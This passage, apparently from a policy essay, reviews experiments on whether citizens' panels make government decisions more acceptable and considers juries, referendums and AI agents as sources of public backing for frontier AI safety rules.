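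Most people seem to want citizens' panels to advise governments rather than bind them. In experiments that Bächtiger reports in *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal*, citizens in the United States, Ireland and Finland chose between panels with different features. They were very reluctant to give panels binding power or autonomy, and they wanted safeguards such as a large panel or a large majority for its recommendations. A jury of 24 that split 13 to 11 would have neither of these safeguards.

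Lafont would keep panels and use them to challenge majority opinion, monitor officials, and alert the public to issues it has not yet noticed. Oregon's panels fit this modest role because they write a page of findings for voters, who then decide. A jury can write findings for parliament in the same way. Its authority then comes from the quality of its reasons, which anyone can check, so citizens don't have to defer to it blindly.

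### Do people accept decisions that a panel backed?

If a jury's backing gives a government political cover, it should make people more willing to accept a decision they dislike. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) tested this on 1,309 Irish adults. Participants first said whether Ireland should introduce a basic income of €200 a week, financed by higher taxes. Each then read an invented account of how the country had decided, and the decision always went against that participant's preference.

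The researchers varied the account at random. In some versions a citizens' assembly had considered the plan, and in others it had not. If there was an assembly, it recommended either the final decision or the opposite. Either parliament or a referendum settled the matter. Participants then rated the fairness of the process and their willingness to accept the result, both from 0 to 10. The published regression results imply these averages:

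| Who decided | Role of the assembly | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | None | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Parliament | Overruled | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Parliament | Followed | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Referendum | None | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Referendum | Overruled | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Referendum | Followed | 6.9 | 7.1 |

An assembly whose advice prevailed raised fairness by 0.96 points and acceptance by 0.58, averaged over both ways of deciding. The gain in acceptance was real but modest, at 22 percent of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary. An overruled assembly raised fairness by 0.45 points but had no clear effect on acceptance. A referendum had a larger effect than an assembly, raising fairness by about 1.5 points and acceptance by about 1.2.

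An assembly's involvement changed the ratings only among people with little trust in politicians. This is encouraging for a government that wants to reach distrustful citizens, though they are among the least likely to answer an invitation to serve.

Participants reacted to a short text about an imaginary decision, and only about 40 percent could afterwards recall exactly what had been decided and how. The main results were similar among those who could. The sample also had too few people with little education or little interest in politics.

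Random selection may add less to a jury's legitimacy than its advocates think. Jacobs and Kaufmann, in *The right kind of participation?*, found that people considered a process with a panel more legitimate than one without any participation, but no more legitimate than one open to anyone. An open public meeting would also be much cheaper than a panel. But outsiders support a panel and its results more when they see its members as people like themselves, according to Van Dijk, Pow and Marien in *How minipublics can help democracy*. Organisers can encourage this by letting jurors introduce themselves to the press, rather than describing them only as a representative sample.

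### When a government ignores its panel

An experiment in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, found that ignoring a panel can leave a government worse off than not holding one. For *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022) had 3,102 people read invented newspaper articles about how to spend an extra €10 million on transport. In some versions, 50 randomly selected citizens recommended two measures, and the Flemish government adopted both, one or neither. In others, the government decided without a panel.

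The table gives the change compared with a government that decided by itself, on scales from 1 to 7:

| What people rated | Both measures adopted | Neither adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the process | +0.64 | −0.64 |
| Willingness to accept the decision | +0.45 | −0.53 |
| Trust in the government on transport | +0.20 | −0.26 |
| Trust in the government in general | No clear effect | −0.24 |

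Adopting only one of the two measures also seemed to lower the ratings, by 0.15 to 0.32 points, although the researchers treat this as exploratory. With full adoption, people who strongly disliked the measures still considered the process fairer, but they were not clearly more willing to accept the measures. The participants came from a volunteer panel with too many men, older people and graduates, so the exact figures may not hold for all Flemings.

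In both experiments, a panel helped most when the government followed it, but only the Flemish experiment found a backlash. There are two possible explanations, both untested. The first is that the designs differed. In Ireland, an overruled assembly had always taken the participant's side, so participants at least learned that a group of informed citizens agreed with them. In Flanders, the panel's proposals were drawn at random and often weren't what the participant wanted. The second is that the Irish had seen several real assemblies, some of whose proposals had failed, and may have expected less.

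An older experiment by John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse suggests why a backlash is plausible. In it, one person decided how to split $20 and always kept $17. Participants who were allowed to speak beforehand considered the decider less fair than did those who were not.

A rough calculation from the Flemish figures suggests that commissioning a panel would, on average, barely change public acceptance. In the OECD's 55 cases, authorities had carried out all of the recommendations in 36 percent, some in 53 percent and none in 11 percent. If citizens reacted as they did in the experiment, acceptance would change by between −0.07 and +0.02 points on average, because the losses from partial adoption would cancel out the gains. The calculation is only a warning, since real panels make dozens of proposals rather than two, and people may forgive a refusal that comes with good reasons. Still,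 it suggests that a government shouldn't hold a jury to gain popularity unless it expects to follow most of the advice.

Support for panels also depends on the results people expect from them. *Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition* (Pilet, Bol and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2020 survey of about 14,000 people in 15 Western European countries. The survey asked whether it was a good idea to let randomly selected citizens make decisions instead of politicians, which is a more radical proposal than an advisory jury. Support was not particularly high. It was strongest among people with less education, those who felt less competent in politics and those who disliked the political elite. It also rose when people learned that their compatriots shared their policy preferences. Some people therefore support panels because they expect a verdict they will like,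 and their support may not last if the verdict goes the other way.

### An experiment nobody has run on AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a jury's backing makes people more willing to accept a frontier AI safety rule. Evidence from basic income and transport is an imperfect substitute, because most people have a direct sense of how taxes and buses affect them. People may defer more to a panel on AI because they know less about the subject, or defer less because they think it should be left to experts.

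Researchers could adapt the Irish design to AI. Participants would read that the government requires outside testing before a company releases a frontier model, which delays new models by three months. One group would read nothing about how the government reached this decision. The other groups would read that it had followed a committee of experts, followed a jury, or overruled a jury that opposed the rule. The comparison between the jury and the experts matters most, because a minister doesn't need a jury to win acceptance if a committee would win just as much.

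The researchers would need about 330 people in each group, or roughly 1,300 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect on acceptance as large as the Irish one. All of them would have to oppose the rule, because people who like a decision tend to accept it however it was made. If only a fifth of the public opposes outside testing, the researchers would have to question about 6,500 people to find that many opponents.

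### What a jury adds to a poll

Governments can learn from surveys, without convening a jury, that people want AI regulated. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, surveyed several countries in April 2025 and concluded that citizens don't want AI rules weakened. *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* (Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people might support minimum standards for all AI systems, whereas the Act sorts systems into tiers by risk.

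Broad support of this kind may not extend to any particular rule. Suppose 75 out of 100 people want frontier AI regulated. Thirty of them want developers to need a licence, 25 want yearly audits, and 20 want companies to pay for any damage but otherwise do as they please. A poll would show a three-to-one majority for regulation, yet the most popular rule is the first choice of only 30 people. Whatever bill the minister drafts, most people may have preferred something else.

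Polls can measure support for each rule separately, but people tend to approve of safety measures when they haven't been told the drawbacks. Jurors can learn that a licence might delay a medical tool by six months, or that audits cost small companies proportionately more than large ones, and then say which rule they still want. The minister gets their ranking of real options and the reasons for it. The EPFL AI Center combined the two methods, using a survey to measure the range of opinion and an assembly to develop proposals.

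A jury's verdict also helps a minister respond to lobbying by AI developers. A developer can dismiss a poll by saying that the public doesn't understand AI and would change its mind if it knew the costs. That objection is harder to make about 24 people who spent a morning questioning the developer's own witness and then voted 20 to 4 for outside testing. The developer could still argue that the briefing was slanted or that the jurors were wrong, but it would then be arguing about the evidence, and the minister could answer with the jury's published reasons.

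This advantage will probably fade. People notice a safety rule every time it delays a product, but its benefit may be a disaster that doesn't happen. People who accepted the rule in its first year may resent it in the fourth, when the jurors who explained it are no longer in the news.

### A verdict that few people hear about

A jury can make a decision more acceptable only to people who have heard of the jury. Members of the Belgian AI panel complained that the press had given their work little coverage. Van Dijk and Lefevere note that all findings about the wider public depend on people being aware of the panel. Their own participants knew about it because the researchers had given them an article to read.

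If a panel raises perceived fairness by 0.96 points among people who know about it, and one person in 20 does, the national average rises by about 0.05 points, too little for any minister to notice. Awareness was much higher in Ireland. Germann and colleagues cite a survey in which about two thirds of voters had heard of the Irish Citizens' Assembly, and about half could identify basic features such as random selection. That assembly had dealt with abortion, on which nearly everyone had an opinion, and a referendum followed. A jury on the burden of proof in model testing will struggle to attract as much attention.

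Publicity also makes a jury's verdict harder to refuse. A government can ignore an obscure panel without consequence, but ignoring a famous one could cause the kind of backlash found in Flanders. A minister who is unsure about the result therefore has a reason to avoid publicizing the jury until it reports, which would remove most of the verdict's political value. Broadcasting the witness sessions from the first day prevents this, provided jurors can still deliberate in private.

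### One country's mandate and another country's companies

A jury can at most speak for the public it was drawn from. A Belgian jury could give a mandate for conditions on AI products sold in Belgium, but not for rules on how an American company trains a model for American customers.

In practice, a jury's rule can also affect people outside the countries it was drawn from, because a company may find it cheaper to build one model for all its markets. If the company adopts a European testing rule everywhere, Brazilians and Indians will use models whose release date depended on European preferences, under a rule they had no say in. They had no say in the company's original release date either, and they could at least read the European jury's published reasons for the rule. Organisers could invite witnesses from countries that the rule would affect, although testimony is a weak substitute for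 a vote.

A domestic verdict may be more useful in negotiations. A minister discussing a treaty on frontier AI can say that voters at home won't accept a deal without inspections, and a well-known jury makes that claim more believable. If hardly anyone has heard of the jury, the other governments will assume the minister can safely drop the demand.

### Referendums and parliamentary votes

A government that wants public backing for a safety rule has several alternatives to a jury, including AI agents that stand in for citizens:

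| Method | What it provides | Main weakness for frontier AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Poll | A count of people who like an idea now | Most have not considered the costs |
| Jury | An informed choice between rules, with reasons | Few people take part, and the rest may never hear of it |
| Referendum | Every voter's chance to say yes or no | The text is hard to revise as models change |
| Parliamentary vote | Binding law, made by people voters can remove | Elections seldom turn on AI |
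| AI agents | Quick estimates of what many people would accept | Nobody has shown that people would stand by the result |

In the Irish experiment, a referendum without an assembly did more for fairness and acceptance than an assembly without a referendum. A referendum also meets Lafont's objection, because everyone can vote. But it suits a stable question with two answers, and safety rules for frontier AI have many details that need regular revision. AI companies could also spend heavily on the campaign. A vote on a principle, such as whether the state may block the release of a dangerous model, would be more practical than a vote on a testing procedure.

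A jury and a referendum can disagree. In 2004, an assembly of 160 citizens in British Columbia almost unanimously proposed a new electoral system. In a referendum the following year, 57.7 percent of voters supported it, but the proposal failed because the government required 60 percent. If the government had treated the assembly's vote as the public's will, it would have overlooked the opposition of about two in five voters.

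Parliament can impose duties on a company, which neither a poll nor a jury can do. But voters choose a party for its policies on taxes, health and much else, so an election victory is weak evidence of whether they want developers to carry the burden of proof. A jury can supply evidence on that narrower question, and members of parliament can then vote on the rule and answer for it at the next election.

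### AI agents that stand in for citizens

The newest proposal would give each citizen an AI agent to deliberate for them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* with 746 Americans, who divided budgets between competing priorities in AI safety. In a budget on AI and privacy, for example, the priorities included people's ownership of their data and limits on government surveillance.

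Each participant tried three methods in random order. In one, an agent interviewed them and then represented them in a discussion with other agents. In another, they joined the discussion themselves, alongside four agents that played invented people. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget. Participants rated their satisfaction with each method from 1 to 10, and the averages were 7.6 for joining the discussion themselves, 6.9 for having an agent represent them and 6.1 for the single model.

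Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and taking part in person, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68 percent matches the results of one satisfaction questionnaire, but when participants compared the three methods directly, the agents closed only about 58 percent of the gap. The study didn't include a discussion among several humans, so it can't show how agents compare with a jury. When asked to imagine such a discussion, participants were evenly split on whether they would prefer it to being represented by an agent.

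In nearly 6,000 further deliberations between agents representing invented people, an agent had more influence on the budget if it was instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less, if it spoke later, or if it ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A citizen whose agent had better-written instructions or ran on a different company's model could therefore have more influence than a neighbour, which lotteries and ballots are designed to prevent. Four in five participants were at least moderately worried about this kind of manipulation.

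When AI agents wrote policies in words instead of dividing a budget, they agreed at the earliest opportunity in all 1,000 deliberations. If human jurors agreed that quickly, a facilitator would suspect that the text was too vague.

Whether an agent can help give a public mandate depends largely on whether it represents a real person. An agent briefed by a citizen has at least some of her authority, while one that represents an invented person has no one's, however realistic that person seems. The citizen also has more control over what she briefs than over a juror she never chose. But she wasn't present when her agent made concessions, and one participant felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could discuss confidential company information that the public can't see. The citizen would then have to accept a conclusion without knowing the evidence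 for it, which requires more blind deference than any jury does.

People may also resist the idea before they have tried it. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans that found an "AI penalty". People were less willing to join a deliberation, and expected it to be worse, if they read that AI rather than humans would carry out tasks such as moderating it. A safety rule based on agents' votes would face the further objection that AI companies had supplied the voters. All the researchers behind the American study are affiliated with Google DeepMind, which would be subject to such rules.

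One recommendation is to use AI agents to amplify human participation without replacing it. After a jury reports, officials may revise a rule several times before it becomes law, and recalling two dozen people for each draft is slow. Agents briefed by the jurors could compare each new draft with the jury's recommendations and flag changes the jurors might reject. The jurors would then read the flagged passages and decide whether to object.
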